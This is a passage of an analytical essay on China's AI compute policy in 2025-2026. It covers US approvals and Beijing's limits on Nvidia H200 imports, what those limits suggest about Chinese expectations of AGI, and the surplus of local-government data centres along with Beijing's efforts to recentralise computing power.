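Trump made a better offer in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under a January rule, China could import no more than half the number of chips sold in the United States, and the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) adds that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips first. This testing was unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who feared that the chips had hidden functions.

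That same week, Chinese customs officers told import agents that the H200 could not enter China, and officials told companies to buy it only if necessary. Two weeks later, Reuters reported the approval for three internet companies. But in May, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that the H200 had yet to earn any revenue in China (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

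Beijing relaxed its position that month. Companies could ask to buy H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, though The Straits Times reported that the total might be under 200,000. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November several large internet companies had about that number.

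US records show that Chinese companies could have bought more advanced chips than they did. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked the Commerce Department for permission to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and it approved 879,000, including some made by AMD. A House committee released the figures on 19 November, and AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 approved for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. That percentage is correct for the approvals, but the records don't show that any of the chips were sent, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the entries are marked "Approved,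 not shipped".

Washington approved about a quarter of the Nvidia chips companies had requested, and Beijing then let in a small fraction of those. For most of 2026, China's limit was tighter than the US limit.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s and similar chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason, according to the Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Washington had issued new export rules the day before Kress's statement. It isn't clear whether Beijing's limits, American politics or Nvidia's own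 caution ended the trade.

At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would cover only 80,000 H200s, while the 600,000 estimated to be stockpiled in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia and its partners still owned most of the stockpile. The second is more likely, since the Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers.

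The allowance of 10,000 chips was enough for a company to keep following the American laboratories, but far too small for it to match their largest training runs. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H200s would take about ten weeks to do the largest training run that Moonshot is likely to have needed for Kimi K3. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them four years, while the whole Hong Kong stockpile of several hundred thousand chips could finish it in under a month.

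### What each party wanted

Laboratories and cloud companies wanted the best chips they could get immediately. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China altogether, cost more than 20 million yuan.

The companies' orders support the same conclusion but are easier to misread. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with American rules, for over $35 billion. That is about 40% of what the three spend on equipment and buildings in a year. But Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of the quantities they requested, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*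 (2026). The prices are better evidence, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has good reason to order ten times what it needs.

Huawei and the smaller Chinese chipmakers gain from a protected market. The Financial Times reported that before the CAC's order of September 2025, regulators asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu how their chips compared with those Nvidia could sell in China, and concluded that the Chinese chips were good enough. Some of the evidence for a ban therefore came from companies that would profit from it. Alibaba and Baidu also had a reason to oppose a ban, since they buy Nvidia's chips as well as designing their own.

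The NDRC and MIIT want China to make its own chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI chips. If the government were mainly concerned with its AI labs' next models, it would have asked for finished Nvidia chips first.

The CAC's concern is security, and it had some grounds for this because members of Congress had proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but a regulator can tell companies to wait without proof of one.

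The rules of summer 2026 look like a compromise among these aims. According to The Information, officials would allow H200s for training while steering companies towards Chinese chips for inference (running finished models for users). Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported that analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up self-sufficiency. The laboratories got a little help with training, which Chinese chips do worst, as DeepSeek's failed training runs on Huawei hardware had shown. Chinese chipmakers kept the inference market, which is larger.

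Beijing put China's chip industry ahead of both adoption and the frontier, and the exception it made to its import limits was for training. If it had put adoption above everything, it would have let in foreign chips for inference, because they would make AI services cheaper and more plentiful.

The rule about location was harder to follow. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Regulators told companies that they could use the chips in Hong Kong, but companies could barely make use of this permission. The city lacks the data centres and perhaps the electricity, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* ("China Said to Allow H200 Imports, ByteDance and Tencent Get 10,000 Each"). With servers and cooling, 600,000 chips would draw about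 840 megawatts, roughly a twelfth of Hong Kong's peak demand.

### Do refused chips mean that Beijing thinks AGI is far off?

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia sold it chips freely. If China's leaders believed that too, and expected the race to end within two or three years, they would have taken every chip on offer. Their refusal suggests that they expect AGI later, or not at all.

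A simple model with invented numbers shows why the date matters. Suppose Chinese factories make 100 units of computing power this year. If Beijing refuses foreign chips, domestic output grows by 60% a year, helped by guaranteed customers. If it accepts them, domestic output grows by only 40% a year, but the country also imports 100 units in each of the first two years, after which Washington cuts off the supply.

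| Total computing power after | Refusing foreign chips | Accepting them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 260 | 440 |
| 3 years | 516 | 636 |
| 4 years | 926 | 910 |
| 5 years | 1,581 | 1,295 |

Two governments could want AGI equally badly and still make different choices about Nvidia chips. One that expects the decisive moment in two years should accept the chips, while one that expects it in five should refuse them.

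The model assumes that protection makes Chinese output grow faster, which is doubtful in the short run. Huawei was already rationing its newest chips in 2026, so it was hardly short of customers, and its output depends more on factories and memory. Protection could still help in the longer run, because a company that is sure of future sales will invest more, and because engineers who can't get Nvidia chips have to fix the faults in Huawei's software. Officials may have refused Nvidia's chips because they overestimated these industrial benefits, whatever they thought about AGI.

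Beijing might also have been bargaining, pretending not to need what Washington offered in order to get Blackwell chips or memory. The sharpest steps of 2025 came during trade talks, which gives this some support. But Trump made a large concession when he allowed exports of the H200, and Beijing still let in very few. A negotiator with a short deadline would probably have taken the H200s and kept asking for more.

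Fear of a later cut-off, a popular explanation for the limits, explains why Beijing would refuse chips only if it worries that they could be shut down remotely, or that laboratories will grow so used to Nvidia's software that they are helpless when the next generation of chips doesn't arrive. The second worry is again about the long run. Nvidia's halt in November makes fear of a cut-off look reasonable, but a buyer who expected one would normally stockpile, because the chips it already owns keep working after the seller stops shipping.

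Officials may instead have thought that Chinese companies had enough foreign computing power from other sources. They were probably not counting on smuggled chips, because in October 2025 customs officers widened their checks to catch those as well. They are more likely to have been counting on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies already used large numbers of chips. The instruction to keep H200s outside the mainland would fit this explanation if the government objected more to where the chips were than to who used them. If so, the refusal harmed the laboratories less than the Hong Kong stockpile suggests. It still harmed them to some extent, because otherwise they would not have paid triple for servers.

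How much the import limits should change a reader's view depends on these alternatives. If a government racing to reach AGI within three years would restrict imports this severely with a probability of 10%, and any other government with a probability of 60%, an undecided reader's estimate that Beijing is in such a race should fall from 50% to 14%. If bargaining, fear of shutdown and overseas computing power raise the first probability to 30%, the estimate falls only to 33%. That is still a larger change than most of the evidence about China's aims can justify. However, the limits are evidence only about the state, and only about a race with a near deadline. They are not evidence against the state hoping to reach AGI in the 2030s with its own chips, and the companies' behaviour suggests that they are racing.

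### When several agencies can say no

The import limits may partly be the result of a process in which many bodies could block a shipment and none was responsible for getting chips to the laboratories. None of these explanations covers that possibility, because they all treat the limits as somebody's decision.

The legal scholar Michael Heller described a similar problem in Moscow in the early 1990s. Shops stood empty while traders sold goods from metal kiosks on the pavement outside. Several public bodies held rights over each shop, and any one of them could stop an entrepreneur from using it. Heller called this the tragedy of the anticommons. In 2026, H200s sat in storage in Hong Kong while companies in Shenzhen, just across the border, could buy them only at several times the normal price.

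Five bodies that must all agree to a shipment can block most imports even if each would approve four out of five. If they decided independently, only about a third of shipments would get through. In practice their objections overlap, so more would get through, but an application that everyone eventually approves can still spend months going from one office to the next.

Officials' incentives make them more likely to refuse imports of Nvidia chips. A CAC official who approves a chip that turns out to have a hidden function may lose their career. An NDRC official who lets in so many Nvidia chips that a Chinese factory loses its orders will face complaints from the factory and its province. But no official will be held responsible if Zhipu's next model comes out four months late for lack of chips. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's science and technology commission ranks high enough to weigh frontier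 progress against the other aims, but as far as outsiders know, it has not overruled the agencies on chips.

In January 2026, customs officers stopped H200 chips, and within two weeks another part of the government approved several hundred thousand of them. By May, companies still had none. The theory of fragmented authoritarianism would predict such contradictions. They are harder to explain if the leadership had clearly decided either to accept the chips or to refuse them.

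The case for deliberate choice is stronger for the period since July. Companies then had a procedure to follow, the NDRC approved purchases, and the preference for Chinese chips in inference matched the Five-Year Plan. Xi has demanded self-reliance in chips for years, so the agencies already had that goal. They had to decide how much delay to the laboratories was acceptable in pursuing it, and there is no sign that any top leader had told them.

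If the limits came mostly from agencies getting in one another's way, they are weaker evidence of whether China's leaders believe in AGI. They are still good evidence that the state was not racing, because the laboratories waited for chips while chipmakers, planners and security officials got most of what they wanted.

The Hong Kong stockpile could soon provide a better test, if the chips are still there. The American rule that took effect on 19 November threatens Chinese companies' access to the overseas computing power they had relied on. If Beijing now lets the H200s in, it was probably counting on those overseas data centres. If it releases them in exchange for memory or better chips, it was bargaining. If the chips stay in storage while Moonshot and Zhipu postpone their models, the case that Beijing has a long time horizon becomes much stronger. If the leadership gave one body responsibility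 for frontier models, with the power to overrule customs and the CAC, the state would have begun to organise for a race.

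## Local governments and the surplus of data centres

While Chinese laboratories waited for Nvidia chips, many data centres backed by local governments stood mostly idle. In July 2025 four unnamed sources estimated that China's computing centres were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity, according to a Reuters investigation in Malay Mail (2025). The idle centres are weaker evidence against a race than they seem, because cities and provinces chose to build many of them, and a frontier laboratory would have little use for most small sites.

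### From a national goal to a local building site

In October 2023, MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set targets for each year to 2025, including a national total of 300 exaflops of computing power. A city can help meet such a target by installing chips, whether or not anyone uses them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build data centres to satisfy such targets, often without considering demand or the local power grid.

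Officials also had personal reasons to hurry. City leaders usually change posts every few years, and their superiors notice a new building more easily than a well-run old one. Everlyn and colleagues found that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months. A mayor can therefore announce one and open it before moving on, leaving any losses to the next mayor. TechSpot's *China's AI craze has led to empty data centers*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review investigation, also partly blames a political system that rewards officials for short-term projects.

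The property slump added to the pressure. Local governments had long depended on selling land rights to developers, but their income from these sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. *China's AI data center boom goes bust* (Tom's Hardware) describes how the slump pushed them towards data centres as a new source of investment. They could offer cheap land and borrow through companies they owned. According to AIwire (2025), private investors joined in to get subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans, and many knew little about AI.

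Local governments could create a surplus even if nobody believed the whole country needed so much capacity. If each of 30 provinces expects to win a tenth of the national market and builds for that share, together they will build three times what the market can use. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that builders also counted on government bodies and state-owned firms as customers, and paid little attention to other demand.

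Beijing encouraged poorer provinces in particular. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, was meant to move data centres to regions with cheap power, and the NDRC pointed out that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs are a small part of the total, because chips and construction are expensive. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* cites a ChinaTalk estimate that electricity is only about 5% of what a 400-megawatt AI site costs over three years. Halving the price of power would save about 2.5%, which is a poor reason to build far from customers and skilled staff.

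Many of these incentives remained in 2026. Hohhot, the city near Huawei's Horinger campus, now budgets 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers for buying computing power, and has set up a 3-billion-yuan fund, according to Lian (2026). Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, a smaller city in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and electricity and has a 2-billion-yuan fund. In Guizhou, one of the poorer provinces, building continues despite heavy local debt, and researchers told The Straits Times that data centres bring limited economic benefits (*China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills*, 2026).

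### Why small centres are bad at large training runs

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, wrote that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips. It said a centre with a few hundred petaflops is enough to run finished models, or to train and adapt small ones. The Wuhan centre is roughly that size.

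Linking small centres doesn't solve the problem, because the chips have to share updates after every batch of text. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter. Sending one full set of updates between two cities at 100 gigabits per second would take 160 seconds. If the chips processed each batch in 20 seconds, they would spend about 90% of their time waiting. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that groups of chips could exchange updates about 500 times less often, but they tested this on models thousands of times smaller.

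Many Chinese centres are also harder to use because they contain both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The two run different software, so engineers have to adapt and test their programs for each. When a training run uses both, the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish, unless engineers give the faster chips more of the work.

Small centres are better suited to serving users, and distance matters less for that than officials once thought. Beijing wanted delays of no more than 20 milliseconds between its data hubs and their users by 2025, but many sites in western China missed that target. Longer delays are a serious problem for high-frequency trading but hardly matter for a chatbot, because the model takes much longer than 20 milliseconds to begin an answer. The small centres could therefore help China spread AI through its economy if they found customers.

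### How large the surplus is

MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by mid-2025, but most reports of a glut of AI data centres concern a much smaller group. China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in late 2024 and almost 400 more planned or under construction, according to a *Science and Technology Daily* article that Irene and Nick cite. TechSpot's count is similar, with over 500 projects announced and at least 150 finished. Helen Fang of HSBC had already said in The Star's *Tech war* (2024) that some state-backed centres were idle because they were too small or too far from the big cities.

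Estimates of how much of this capacity goes unused are rough. Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of new computing capacity was idle, while Reuters' sources put use at 20% to 30%. These figures don't confirm each other, because the first is an upper limit for new sites, the second is a general estimate from four people, and neither report explained what counted as use.

A data centre's reported utilisation can differ several-fold depending on how it is defined. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that operators should measure three things: how much of the planned equipment is installed, how much of that customers have reserved, and how much of the time it does useful work. Suppose a centre has installed 60% of its planned equipment, customers have reserved 80% of that, and the reserved equipment is busy half the time.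 Its owner can truthfully advertise 80% use, although only 24% of the planned capacity is doing useful work. One centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city had filled under half its racks and was using less than 30% of its installed servers, or under 15% of what it was built to hold.

Reuters found over 100 cancelled data centre projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in the whole of 2023. Procurement documents showed state investment of 2.4 billion yuan in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion in the first part of 2025, mostly in Xinjiang. These documents probably miss some local spending, but the 2024 figure is about a seventh of what Alibaba alone invested in the year to September 2026, so waste in local projects is weak evidence of how well China's largest buyers use their chips.

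Rents show how the market has changed since. In early 2025 a server with eight H100s rented for 75,000 yuan a month, down from a peak of about 180,000. Some owners switched their machines off because renting them out would have lost money, and others tried to sell their chips but found few buyers. In the Beijing region the rent was 65,000 yuan in June 2026 but 96,000 in November, according to the finance portal CFi.CN. Demand had grown in the meantime. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) reports that Chinese AI models were handling more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier.

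By late 2026 China had too many of some chips and too few of others. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes a shortage of advanced computing power while cheaper equipment sits unused because of incompatible software and poor coordination. Zheng made the same point in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Places with cheap power lack customers, and many sites are suited only to small jobs, while training requires large clusters. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending rose just 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it could not buy enough chips. Everlyn and colleagues find high vacancy in China's data centres but also new AI sites that fill up quickly, so they reject the popular idea that the centres are simply empty. They estimate that ByteDance alone occupies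 a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity.

### The same chips in one cluster or 50 cities

An example with invented numbers shows how much the location of chips matters. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each as fast as an H100 and running at 40% of its top speed during training. They could all be in one cluster that is busy 90% of the time, or 50 cities could have 2,000 each and use them 30% of the time. The training times below assume that all the chips in the cluster, or in one city, are used only for training.

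| | One cluster | 50 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the national total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips busy at an average moment | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Most chips that can train one model together | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Time to train Kimi K3 (high estimate) | 7 days | 1 year |
| Time to train a model like Grok 4 | 5 months | 20 years |

The two countries would report the same computing power, but one could do three times as much useful work and train a model 50 times as fast. An American analyst who knew only the total would badly overestimate the slower country's ability to reach the frontier.

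The total is no better as a guide to intent, because it would be the same whether the leadership had decided to build a frontier model or 50 mayors had each wanted a data centre. It would also be misleading to read the idle chips as a lack of interest in training large models, because the country's laboratories are desperate for a cluster that doesn't exist.

China is somewhere between the two. At the end of 2025 it had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips (GMT8 Press, *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second*, 2026), and Horinger is larger than any of the imaginary cities. The scattering of chips that ChinaTalk's Skeptic described still limited what China could train, but it reflected local incentives at least as much as disbelief in AGI.

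### Did the same method work for solar panels and electric cars?

Defenders of local overbuilding can point to solar panels and electric cars, two industries in which it ended well for China. In the 2000s the city of Wuxi backed Suntech, which became the world's largest maker of solar panels before its main Chinese unit went bankrupt in 2013. Many other cities backed rivals, the survivors kept cutting costs, and China came to control more than 80% of every main stage of panel production. About 500 companies had registered to make electric vehicles by 2019, and most of them soon disappeared. The city of Hefei rescued the carmaker NIO in 2020, and BYD overtook Tesla in sales of battery-electric cars in 2025.

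Those industries were wasteful even when they succeeded. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in DigiChina that China installed 315 gigawatts of solar power last year, while its factories can make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels annually. On this view, idle data centres are a normal result of letting many local governments try. Central planners could not have picked BYD as a winner in advance, and they may be no better at choosing where to put computing power.

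The comparison works well for buildings and power supplies. Chinese companies have learned to build data centres quickly and cheaply, and an empty building with a good grid connection will be useful when more chips arrive. Sixth Tone similarly argues that idle centres could later serve other industries, such as cloud computing or video games, if their owners keep them open. In Zhengzhou, a new centre has reportedly given local technology firms free computing vouchers.

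It also partly holds for chipmakers. Local centres that buy Huawei's chips give the company revenue and users who report faults, much as early subsidies helped panel makers to improve. But advanced chips are scarce, so DeepSeek and Tencent cannot use the good ones that stand idle in remote cities, whereas a surplus of solar factories did not deprive the best factory of anything it couldn't replace.

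The comparison with solar panels is weakest for the data centres. Manufacturers learn to make better panels by producing them, but a city doesn't learn to make better chips by buying servers. Solar panels last for 25 years or more, but if an AI chip is competitive for five years, leaving it idle for two wastes 40% of its useful life. Panels from 50 factories can also supply one power grid, while 50 small clusters can't easily train one model. Overbuilding may therefore help China adopt AI and develop its chip industry, but it helps much less in a race to the frontier.

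### Beijing tries to regain control

At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi complained that officials always proposed the same few projects (AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles) and asked whether every province had to develop these industries. He also said that leaders should look at a place's debt as well as its growth and big projects. His question is consistent with a government worried about waste, but it is only weak evidence that China is not racing for the frontier, since a leader who wanted AGI quickly would also object to chips standing idle in the wrong places.

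The NDRC had already begun a national review of data centres in early 2025, tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small projects. A person familiar with the rules told Reuters that developers would need a signed agreement with a buyer and would have to reach a minimum rate of use. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government called for the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer interprets as a reassertion of central authority over where it goes.

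Local governments kept building. In July 2026 officials in Shatian, a town in Guangdong, announced a data and computing park on a barren island, costing 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion). *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) also describes a 5-billion-yuan centre in Jiashan county, near Shanghai. Its first phase has a capacity of 15,000 petaflops, equivalent to roughly 15,000 H100s, and officials say it will train new AI models. That is close to DeepSeek's whole stock of chips, so if the figure is accurate, some local projects are no longer small.

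The main remedy for existing sites is a national computing network. MIIT and the three state telecoms companies want to connect data centres so that a customer can order computing power without knowing where it is or which chips supply it. CAICT's deputy chief engineer, Chen Yili, presented a target of linking public computing power nationwide by 2028. CGTN (2026) reported that a national platform had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing power by the end of March 2026.

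That is 73%. A connection lets officials monitor a centre and send it work, but the percentage doesn't show how much work they have sent. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at the Henan subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, told Guiyang Daily that moving jobs between centres had raised use across its network from under 50% to full load. Sugon sells the equipment, and full load is a surprisingly good result. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, warned that such a network is far more complicated than just adding computing power, because each job needs a particular mix of chips and storage close enough to its data.

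Even a perfect network would mostly cut waste. In the example of the 50 cities, raising use from 30% to 60% would double the useful work without adding chips, but the largest group of chips that could train one model would still be 2,000. This helps hospitals and small firms more than it helps Moonshot. Osaji also sees the network as a way to give Chinese companies cheap computing power, and the planners promised to lower its cost for small and medium-sized businesses.

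The government now also wants large clusters, which are a better sign of preparation for frontier training. In September 2026 MIIT called for the "orderly deployment" of clusters with 100,000 or more chips, according to OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030*. Two months earlier, Sugon had shown the first such cluster built with Chinese technology, the Dawning 8000, in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Reducing local waste would not by itself require clusters this large.

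The timetable is less urgent than the size of the clusters suggests. The Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) gives MIIT's target for AI computing power as 9,800 exaflops by 2030, up from 2,185. That requires growth of about 40% a year, but the official total grew by 18% in the first three months of 2026 alone. This shows that Chinese planners have not ordered an emergency programme, but it doesn't prove that they are relaxed about the frontier, because they often set targets they expect to beat.

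It is also unclear whether laboratories will get the new clusters. Bloomberg Law reported in *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) that state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centres in a planned 2-trillion-yuan network. Trivium China notes in *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had announced that sum in January 2025 and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year. Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, in Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, expect any larger state investment to go mainly to chips rather than frontier laboratories.

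So far, recentralising has mainly been a way to cut waste, make AI cheaper to use and guarantee sales for Chinese chips. But it would also make a later race easier, because a government that controls a few very large clusters can reassign them far more quickly than it can collect chips from hundreds of cities. The clusters would become part of a race if Beijing gave one laboratory most of a 100,000-chip cluster for several months and made the telecoms companies turn away paying customers. If the operators instead rent them out in small pieces to thousands of firms, the clusters will do the same work as the local centres more efficiently.
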